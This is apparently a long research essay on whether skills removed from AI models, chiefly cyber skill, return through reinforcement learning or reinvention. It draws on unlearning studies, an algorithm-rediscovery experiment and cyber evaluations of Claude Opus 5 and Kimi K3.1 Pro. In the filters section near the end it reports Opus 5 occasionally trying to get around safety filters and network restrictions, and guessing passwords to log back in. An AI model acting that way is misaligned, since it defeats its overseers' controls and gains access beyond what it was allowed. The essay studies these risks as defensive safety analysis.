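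Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after RL, which they defined broadly enough to include DPO. They found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of the weights were unchanged. If the block on a removed skill sits in weights that RL doesn't change, research training might leave the block intact.

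Much of this apparent stability probably comes from rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits, and RL often makes changes too small to show up in it. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed just as well, but the weights that had stayed the same now changed too.

Even if reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, it could still bring back a removed skill. In one model with 8 billion parameters, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same, but about 1.5 billion changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found such changes in nearly every part of the models they examined, apart from some small normalization layers. Shone and Dunlap brought back suppressed answers by restoring only a few dozen neurons, so a small change in the wrong direction could be enough to undo a removal.

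The KL result is limited in a different way, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on answers to the new task, which may be no guide to how the model answers questions on a removed subject. The divergence also increases little when a rare behaviour becomes more frequent. If an answer that uses a removed skill rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, that change alone would add only about 0.1 to the divergence, using natural logarithms. If a common kind of answer fell from half of all answers to a tenth, that would add about 0.5. The measure is therefore much better at detecting lost abilities than returning ones.

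According to one mathematical argument, RL under certain conditions settles on the policy closest to the model it started from, among those that earn the full reward. This doesn't keep a removed skill from returning when the task rewards that skill. If only attempts that exploit a software flaw earn the full reward, the closest policy that earns it exploits the flaw.

To keep removed skills from returning, developers could penalize the model for moving away from its original version (a KL penalty), but it would then improve more slowly at research. Goel and colleagues found that a small model satisfied 29.7% of rubric items without a KL penalty and 23.3% with one. Leaving the penalty out doesn't necessarily cause a large shift, since the RL models in *RL's Razor* stayed close to their starting point without one.

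Some supervised experiments also suggest that longer training could strengthen a removal. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, then on a version with half of its rules deleted. The longer this second stage lasted, the more steps the networks needed to relearn the deleted rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. Research training might suppress a skill in the same way if attempts that use it keep scoring below their group's mean. But the deleted rules still returned when the training data contained them.

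*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that its unlearning method, JensUn++, prevented relearning in one harmless setting, so at least one method can avoid relearning from harmless data. The removed knowledge also stayed suppressed while the models unlearned other topics. The tests used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and did not include reinforcement learning on research tasks.

### The missing experiment

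No published experiment seems to have removed a skill from a language model, trained the model by RL on other tasks and measured whether the skill returned. In the closest experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on worked solutions and then by RL, and only afterwards tried to remove its ability in three areas of mathematics. They did not train it again after the removal.

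Their results suggest that if RL restored a skill, removing it a second time could damage other skills. Gradient ascent on all the weights reduced the number of problems solved in the three areas from 45 to 22 out of 150, but it also reduced the number solved in other areas from 77 to 56 out of 200. Their own method, MAST, changes only selected weights in the model's attention layers. With MAST, the model still solved 76 problems in the other areas, but the number solved in the three areas fell only from 45 to 37.

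It is also unclear how much of the removed ability came from RL. The model solved 43 of the 150 problems before RL. RL added only two, while MAST removed eight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about removing mathematical ability from a model that has gone through RL than about removing ability it gained from RL.

Repeating the cross-domain test on password-locked models would be a first step towards the missing experiment and would require fairly few resources. A researcher could lock a model on mathematics and code, use RL on mathematics alone and check whether its coding ability returns. The same training on an unlearned model could then test a less artificial removal. If the removed skill gave no advantage on any training task, recovery beyond that of a control model would suggest that RL had weakened the suppression. Adding tasks that reward the skill would show how much faster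 it returns with that incentive.

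## Reinventing removed algorithms

A research assistant might rediscover a removed skill with no change to its weights, as well as regain it through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested rediscovery on well-known algorithms, the step-by-step methods programs use to solve problems. Finding such methods is a normal part of research, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of whether an assistant can use its research ability to rebuild something a developer has removed. The algorithms were harmless and the models were small.

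### The experiment

The researchers chose 20 algorithms for tasks such as finding routes, searching text and multiplying matrices. They removed one at a time, so a model that had unlearned one algorithm kept the other 19. The three open models they used were Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters each, and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B reason at length before they answer.

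To make the models unlearn each algorithm, the researchers used group-based RL that rewarded readable answers revealing nothing about it. The forget set for each algorithm contained only 40 to 60 questions about the concept, such as how to find the shortest path through a network. It left out the programming tasks used later in the test so that the models would not just learn to refuse them. The researchers also began each answer with "Okay, I remember it", which made it harder for the models to earn the reward by opening with a refusal. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of answers to test questions revealed nothing about the algorithm, depending on the model.

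Each unlearned model then got a programming task that called for the missing algorithm. The time limit was only slightly longer than the standard algorithm needed, so a correct but slower program failed. The model could run code in a Python interpreter before submitting it. When a submission failed, a verifier explained what was wrong with it, and the model tried again. By default, the verifier was the same unlearned model, instructed not to mention the correct solution.

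The prompt contained either no hint, a high-level hint about the approach, or a step-by-step description of the algorithm in ordinary language. At each hint level, the researchers ran 128 trials across eight versions of the task. They call the share of successful trials the recovery rate. Unlike Deeb and Roger's measure of the same name, it involves no comparison with the original model.

### What the models rebuilt

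The table gives success rates in percent with no hint, a high-level hint and a step-by-step hint.

| Algorithm | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 88.3 → 95.3 → 100.0 | 8.6 → 35.9 → 50.0 | 55.5 → 70.3 → 85.9 |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths) | 34.4 → 81.2 → 96.1 | 0.0 → 83.6 → 87.5 | 22.7 → 41.4 → 96.1 |
| Moore Vote (majority item) | 0.0 → 3.1 → 87.5 | 0.0 → 5.5 → 43.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 100.0 |
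| KMP (text search) | 0.0 → 3.1 → 85.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 31.2 | 0.0 → 15.6 → 56.2 |
| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 0.0 → 0.0 → 88.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 25.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 35.2 → 40.5 → 73.2 | 6.6 → 13.3 → 46.6 | 30.1 → 38.8 → 72.5 |
| Algorithms solved at least once | 11 → 14 → 20 | 6 → 9 → 16 | 10 → 13 → 20 |

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any trial without hints. The averages hide large differences between algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in about 60% of trials on the ten algorithms it could recover and never recovered the other ten.

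Difficulty explains much of the divide. Zhao and colleagues used the difficulty ratings that Luogu, a programming practice site, gives the standard problem for each algorithm. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at levels 2 and 3 without a hint, but none recovered any of the six at levels 4 to 7.

Moore Vote is the exception among the easier algorithms. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and one counter. It adds 1 to the counter when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and picks a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. The program takes only a few lines, but it isn't obvious that the procedure works. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded every time when the prompt included the steps, so it could write the program but hadn't come up with the procedure on its own.

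### Dijkstra and Strassen

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. It records the best distance found so far to each point. At each step it picks the nearest point u that it has not yet visited, then checks whether going through u shortens the route to each neighbour v:

dist(v) ← min(dist(v), dist(u) + w(u, v))

where w(u, v) is the length of the link. The task required this in about N² + M steps for N points and M links. Bellman–Ford, which the model still knew, goes through every link up to N − 1 times and so takes about N × M steps. For 1,000 points and a million links, the difference is between two million steps and a billion.

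In one successful run, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first rejected two known methods as too slow and decided to submit a program even if it was wrong. Its next program treated every link as having the same length. The verifier pointed out the mistake, so the model submitted Bellman–Ford, which ran out of time. In the fourth round, it proposed scanning all the unprocessed points for the one with the smallest distance, and the program passed.

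The model may have recalled the standard version of Dijkstra's algorithm and changed one detail, rather than inventing that last step. It wrote that the required speed was possible "if we don't use a heap", and a heap is a data structure that many versions of the algorithm use to find the nearest point. Dijkstra also had the lowest forgetting rate of any algorithm on each of the three models, so some of its 55.5% success rate probably comes from incomplete unlearning.

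Strassen's algorithm is much harder to find by small steps. The ordinary way to multiply two large matrices is to cut each into four blocks and multiply pairs of blocks, which takes eight multiplications. Strassen's method takes seven, and repeating it on ever smaller blocks reduces the total work from about n³ to about n^2.807 for matrices with n rows. The first of its seven products is

M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)

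and the top left block of the answer is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇. None of the seven products is itself a block of the answer. A model that found six of them would still have nothing useful, so partial progress offers little guidance.

All three models scored 0% on Strassen without hints. However, both Qwen models had also scored 0% before unlearning, so only Gemma-4-12B's failure could be an effect of the removal. The step-by-step hint lists all seven products and explains how to combine them, so Gemma-4-12B's 88.3% with that hint measures its ability to implement the method rather than discover it.

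### What feedback added

Without a verifier, the models wrote less after each failure and often stopped exploring. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse". In one run, Qwen3-4B-Thinking treated the required speed as a mistake in the question and kept submitting Bellman–Ford until round 20.

An earlier version of the paper, with 10 algorithms, reports how much feedback helped. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate rose from 9.5% with no verifier to 21.8% when the model checked its own work. It rose to 34.8% when the verifier was DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model that still knew the algorithms. But the model's own feedback added no algorithms to the five it could already recover, and DeepSeek's added only Prim's algorithm, which the model recovered in 2 of 128 trials (1.6%).

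The transcripts suggest that the verifier's feedback helps when the right approach is among those the model will eventually try. The verifier can report that a program is too slow or gives a wrong answer, which keeps the model working and helps it correct mistakes, but it does not supply the missing idea. In a failed Dijkstra run, the verifier repeatedly explained that Bellman–Ford was too slow, but the model kept returning to it.

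### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

The earlier version also tested whether RL on the problem itself could help. The researchers took five combinations of algorithm and hint level on which Qwen3-4B-Thinking had never succeeded, and trained the model on each for up to 30 steps. A correct program with running time T received a reward of 1/T, and an incorrect one received 0. Even a slow correct program therefore received some reward, so the model could improve gradually.

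Of the five, only Strassen with a step-by-step hint succeeded. KMP without a hint and Prim with a high-level hint earned moderate rewards throughout but never became fast enough. Moore Vote without a hint never earned any reward, nor did Manacher (an algorithm for finding palindromes) with a high-level hint.

When every attempt in a group failed, the researchers added an imaginary perfect attempt to the calculation, so that training still pushed the model away from the failures. This discourages bad ideas but gives the model no information about which other idea to try, and it did not help with Moore Vote or Manacher.

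The Strassen result is weak evidence for rediscovery because the model had the steps in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the training amplified promising attempts that a strong hint had made possible. The revised version no longer lists the result among its main findings. In its experiments, the same model succeeds in 25% of trials with a step-by-step hint but without RL.

Thirty steps on a small model are also too few to show what RL cannot do. *DELTA*, a benchmark of artificial programming problems, tests whether RL can teach a model to solve types of problem that it has tried many times without a single success. Sun, Cao and colleagues write in a post about the work that RL can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

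### Reinvention or memory

The revised paper treats the success rates as an approximate upper bound on reinvention, because unlearning may leave behind some knowledge that should help the model. A model that had never seen the algorithm would presumably do no better. The earlier version said the successes suggested a "genuine capacity for algorithmic invention", but the revised one concludes that current systems have limited ability to make such innovations.

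The earlier version used UNDO, Lee and colleagues' method of damage and repair, to check for leftover knowledge. The same five algorithms remained recoverable, although some success rates changed a lot. But α, the share of the unlearned model to replace, was only 0.1, far below what Lee and colleagues had needed for arithmetic. The check was probably too mild to remove much hidden knowledge.

Unlearning may also discourage a model from pursuing ideas that it could have found by itself, which is a reason to doubt the upper bound. The training rules published with the earlier version withheld the reward when a model mentioned that a heap or Prim's algorithm could be used to solve the shortest-path problem. In failed runs from the revised version, the model considers processing points in order of distance, then drops the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm". Prim's algorithm builds a network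 instead of finding routes, but it also repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited point. A model that had never been trained on Dijkstra's algorithm would not have gone through unlearning and might have followed the idea further.

Another experiment shows that a model can fail even when its knowledge is intact. Zhao and colleagues prevented models from writing words related to the algorithm's name, without changing the weights, and success rates dropped by 19–39%. The name seems to help a model retrieve the method, so a low success rate after unlearning may be partly due to the loss of this cue.

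A skill is available whether an assistant reinvents it or remembers it, but the difference matters when a developer chooses how to remove it. Filtering the training data would prevent many of the successes if most depend on leftover knowledge, but it would not help much if they are real reinventions. Repeating the experiment on a model whose training data never contained the algorithm would distinguish between these possibilities, but the researchers considered training such a model too expensive.

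### From algorithms to the three skills

The experiment suggests that a small model can rebuild a removed component if it can find it by combining familiar parts and testing the result, but usually can't if the component depends on an unexpected idea. Cyber skill probably includes both kinds of component. Anyone who debugs software could easily think of feeding a program unusual inputs until it crashes, but specialists took years to develop some methods of turning a crash into control of the machine.

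Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how much of a dangerous skill would return. The removals were narrow. A model that lost Dijkstra's algorithm kept Bellman–Ford, Prim's algorithm and the rest of computer science, and removing a whole field would leave less related knowledge to build from. On the other hand, the test accepted only programs as fast as the standard algorithm. Someone who wants to break into a computer can use any method that works, so an assistant could fail to rediscover a removed technique and still break in with a clumsier one.

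Persuasion and strategic skill fit the design less well. A Python interpreter gives an exact answer within seconds, but an assistant that tries to persuade someone gets slow and ambiguous feedback. That should make complex techniques harder to rediscover. Simple ones, such as appealing to what a person already wants, may need no experiments.

A larger assistant could rebuild more than these models did, because it can usually consider more possibilities at once, notice its own mistakes and connect ideas from distant fields. But parameter count alone does not explain the differences in this experiment. The two Qwen models are the same size, yet the one that reasons at length averaged 30.1% without hints and the other 6.6%. Gemma-4-12B, with three times as many parameters, averaged only 35.2%. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap between the Qwen models, since the weaker one was also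 worse at programming before unlearning. Still, developers who train an assistant to reason better about research may also make it better at rediscovering removed algorithms.

More attempts would also help, because 128 failures do not rule out a rare success, and an assistant that can test its own work needs to succeed only once. The study included its largest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, only in the test that blocked the algorithms' names, so it did not measure how much a larger model can rebuild after unlearning.

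## Claude Opus 5: cyber skill without cyber training

Zhao and colleagues left open how much of a removed skill a more capable model could rebuild. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in July 2026, provides some evidence. Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber tasks, but it was much better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its results concern a related risk, that a model gains cyber skill while its developer trains it for other work. They can't show a removed skill returning, because nobody had removed one from Opus 5.

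Anthropic had tried to limit cyber skill before Opus 5, first by experimenting with reducing it in Opus 4.7 and then by leaving cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) has since added Opus 5.5 to the series.

### The attempt to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, because of the cybersecurity risks such models pose. It planned to test new safeguards on weaker models first, beginning with Opus 4.7. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic wrote that during the model's training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce cyber skills more than the model's other abilities. Unlearning has the same aim. The announcement doesn't describe the method or report any measured effect.

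Test scores offer some indirect evidence. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (thezvi) collects cyber scores from the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (花叔, 2026) translates the same card into Chinese, including its results on AI research tasks.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking-competition challenges) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
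| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 41× | 62× |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 66% | 71% | 77% |

Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at the research tasks but hardly any better at the cyber tasks. A successful reduction would produce this pattern. gentic.news describes the flat CyberGym score as a policy choice, but these figures don't show what Opus 4.7 would have scored without the experiment. Cybench was also too easy to show much of a difference.

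On one measure, however, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6. The Firefox test gives partial credit to a model that gains some control over the program without completing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Opus 4.6 got this far in 22.8% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 45.2%. Anthropic later gave a lower figure of 35.2% for Opus 4.7, which is still a clear rise. The experiment also can't explain why Opus 4.7 was so far behind Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.6 had been just as far behind.

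Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it scored 78.8% on CyberGym without safeguards, up from 73.1% for Opus 4.7, and produced working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, up from 1.2%. It did slightly worse on OSS-Fuzz, in which models look for flaws without any clues. Its best grade was 0.6 out of 1, on one target, while Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 on three.

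Some of the rise could be removed skills returning if Anthropic made Opus 4.8 by training Opus 4.7 further, but not if it started from a model that never went through the reduction. The system card describes the training too generally to tell which happened.

### What Anthropic left out of training

In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* said the company had intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes the model's cyber skill to "general improvements in capability rather than targeted training".

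Avoiding cyber tasks in training is a much weaker measure than filtering cyber material out of the data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It used classifiers to filter this data, but did not name cybersecurity among the subjects it filtered out. Opus 5 was therefore probably trained on a lot of text about software flaws and how people exploit them. The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro went further and removed cyber material from the training data.

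Training on ordinary programming also continued, and Anthropic reports some of its largest gains there. Opus 5 more than doubled the performance of Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench, a coding test. It also found the root cause of a bug in a widely used package manager and fixed a case that the project's own patch had missed. A research assistant needs the same debugging ability, which overlaps with the ability to find security flaws.

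### Opus 5 compared with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, its strongest model for cyber tasks at the time. Four of the tests work as follows:

- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw and develop an exploit for it, and its grade depends on whether it only crashes the program or gains control of it.
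- The Firefox test supplies 50 kinds of crash that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the browser. The model has five attempts per kind to turn one of the crashes into a working exploit.
- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It counts how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit the model completes.
- CyScenarioBench, developed by the security company Irregular, simulates attacks in several stages on networks with defensive monitoring and imitation employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

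Anthropic ran all four tests with its safeguards off. The last column of the table shows Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 divided by the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
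| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 had no earlier, higher score to return to, so the share of the gap closed is not a recovery fraction.

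Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 on the early stages of an attack but was further behind on complete attacks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them. The evidence about finding flaws comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz. The Firefox test gives the model the crashes, so partial credit there measures a first step in exploitation.

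The near tie on OSS-Fuzz might also reflect a limit of the test. Mythos Preview had scored on about 77% of the targets, so three models of differing strength finished close together. If the remaining targets are too hard for all three, the test can't show which model is best at finding flaws.

A fifth test, ExploitGym, has 869 real flaws and gives the model either two or six hours. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours but fell behind with six, apparently because Mythos 5 makes better use of the extra time. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which makes the exact counts less reliable.

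Opus 5 slightly outscored Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from general release three months earlier, on two measures. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps on ExploitBench and gained at least partial control in 86.8% of Firefox attempts. It was ahead of Opus 5 on full exploits, with 70.8% on Firefox in a later run and 12 on OSS-Fuzz. Even so, leaving out cyber tasks had not kept Opus 5 well below the level that worried Anthropic in April.

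### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. These are simulated networks with weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model starts inside the network and has to link several attacks to reach a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic published the institute's findings in the system card.

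Opus 5 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Only Mythos Preview has completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not finish it but got further on average than Mythos 5.

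The institute concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5. The results differ partly because the tests require different skills. Writing a browser exploit means turning a memory error into control of the program, often by a route nobody has documented for that flaw. The ranges contain planted weaknesses of common kinds, and much of the difficulty is in finding them and using them in the right order. Opus 5 could be worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits but about as good at finding and combining common weaknesses.

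CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation. It also tests long, multi-step attacks, but Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its challenges and Mythos 5 47.0%. One possible reason is that CyScenarioBench's simulated networks respond to attackers, whereas the institute's ranges only record suspicious activity, so an attacker that makes more mistakes would be penalized less there.

Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a real difference, since eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The institute's judgement about practical danger is narrower and better supported. It considers Opus 5 able to attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, but does not conclude the same about networks with active defenders.

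### Whether general training explains the gain

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can't confirm it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on the release, Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods. Opus 5 may be larger than Opus 4.8, or may have been trained on more text about security.

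Some of the improvement might come from training on text about the test problems. The V8 and Firefox flaws are known and patched, and Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so it may include public discussions of them. This is much less likely for CyScenarioBench, because Irregular wrote its challenges from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5 still improved on that test, but only by a factor of 1.4.

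Text generated by other models is another possible source of Opus 5's cyber skill. Lee and colleagues found that a student model learns what its teacher's outputs reveal. If some of the text came from a model with strong cyber skill, Opus 5 could have picked up useful habits from it, even if none of the tasks was about security. Anthropic has not described this text in enough detail to tell whether that happened.

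The jump from 2 to 99 full exploits also makes the change look more abrupt than it probably was. Suppose that a full exploit takes five stages, and that each stage has a 35% chance of success. An attempt then succeeds with probability

0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005

If the chance at each stage rises to 75%, the probability becomes

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

ExploitBench has 41 flaws, and Anthropic ran five trials on each in two versions of the test, which makes 410 attempts if each version had its own five trials. If the stages of an attack were independent and equally difficult, roughly doubling the chance of success at each stage would raise the expected number of full exploits from about 2 to about 97, close to the actual results. Real stages don't meet those assumptions, but the example shows how moderate improvements in reading code, noticing mistakes and trying again could make a long attack possible almost suddenly.

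The success rate affects what reinforcement learning could do next. At 2 successes in 410 attempts, about 7% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a full exploit, compared with about 99% at 99 successes in 410. At the higher rate, if research training happened to reward exploits, GRPO would have a success to reinforce in nearly every group. General training can therefore make it much easier for later rewards to strengthen a skill, even if nobody rewarded that skill at first.

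A matched comparison would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic could train two copies of the same model, one with cyber tasks and one without, and test both before and after further training on research. Anthropic has published no such comparison. To test whether a removed skill returns, it would also need a third copy that had learned the skill and then lost it through unlearning.

### Whether leaving out cyber tasks helped

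Opus 5 is still weaker than Mythos 5 at exploitation, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this as a deliberate result of its training. Anthropic's other evaluations support that view. It judges the two models comparable at AI research and development, so a general lack of research ability is unlikely to explain the difference in full exploits. A developer who wants a capable research assistant with limited cyber skill would hope for this combination.

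But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger at biology research and ranks Opus 5 below Fable 5 in overall intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. So some of the difference in exploitation may come from general ability or size. The comparison would isolate the effect of cyber training only if Mythos 5 had received such training and the models were otherwise alike.

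Training without cyber tasks may have slowed the growth of Opus 5's exploitation skill, but the model still wrote a working exploit in more than half of its Firefox attempts. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic relies mainly on filters for the public versions of its models. The filters for Opus 5 first examine the model's activations for signs of a harmful request. They send suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Users can ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, but the filters block requests to search compiled programs for flaws or to write exploits. Security professionals can apply for exemptions.

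With an earlier version of these filters in place, Opus 4.8's CyberGym score fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and it earned no points in the Firefox test. But the filters do not remove any skill from the weights. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and so the same underlying skill, although Bloomberg Law described it in a headline as a model "without cyber capabilities".

If the assistant is misaligned, it may itself look for a way around the filter. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 during internal use and found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain improper access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the aim was always to finish the user's task. In one case, a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of Opus 5, which then tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Guessing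 passwords takes hardly any cyber skill, so removing advanced skills would probably not have prevented the attempt.

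## Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber material taken out of training data and environments

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training but published no scores for a matching model that had practised them. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, has published such a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyber material from two stages of training and tested the model against a similar version trained with it. This is the nearest thing to a controlled test on a model of frontier size. Moonshot tried to hold back the skill during training, and nobody had removed anything from the starting model's weights.

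### How the material got in

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of domains at once. Post-training is the last stage of development, in which fine-tuning and RL turn a text predictor into a system that carries out tasks. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, usually with more code, mathematics and technical writing. Mid-training resembles the annealing stage of the Deep Ignorance models.

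*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an article based on Moonshot's post and written with some help from AI, reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security text in the mid-training data and security tasks among its RL environments. An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a program that scores the result.

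Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* also describes the material as having got in naturally. Stray text could easily get in that way, but somebody has to build an RL task and write a program to score it. Perhaps Moonshot collected environments from many sources to teach programming, and nobody checked how much hacking practice they included.

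Moonshot then removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Neither article mentions filtering the pretraining data, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their models' training data from the start.

### The comparison

Moonshot's internal test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with exploit protections switched on. It solves a task if it makes the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

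The version trained on the cyber material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. A table in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, adds GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI.

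| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

Filtering took away 9.5 points, about a tenth of the unfiltered version's score. The score of K3 allows a more useful comparison, with the skill gained since the previous model:

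(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

Filtering therefore prevented about a sixth of the gain, and the released model is still far better at writing exploits than K3.

Even that sixth is uncertain. The smallest test that could produce all five scores has 21 tasks, and on such a test the two versions differ by only two tasks, with four failures for the filtered version and two for the unfiltered one. If filtering had no effect and those six failures were split at random, the filtered version would still get four or more of them about a third of the time. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the scores and make the evidence somewhat stronger.

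The test may also understate the effect of filtering, because the unfiltered version failed only 9.5% of the tasks. Filtering doubled that to 19%, and a harder test might have shown a wider gap. ExploitGym, a test with 869 real flaws that Anthropic also used, would be more suitable because K3.1 Pro scored only 20.7% on it in IT之家's table. The table has no score for the unfiltered version.

A few more attempts could make up for the filtering. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, solving 81% of them within three attempts would imply a chance of about 0.425 per attempt:

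1 − (1 − 0.425)³ ≈ 0.81

A fourth attempt would raise the total to about 89%, close to what the unfiltered version achieved with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this calculation implies. Still, it suggests that the filter gives little protection against an attacker or assistant that can keep trying.

All of these K3.1 Pro scores come from Moonshot, and The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the comparison. Two training runs can also end with slightly different abilities by chance, and the difference here may be two tasks. It is unclear whether Moonshot replaced the removed tasks with others. If it did, the filtered version had more practice at something else, perhaps general coding.

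### Where the remaining skill came from

K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than K3 after training without the security material that Moonshot had found and removed. Independent testing supports K3's low starting point. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the leading models on cyber tasks. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and produced no full exploit for any of the 41 flaws.

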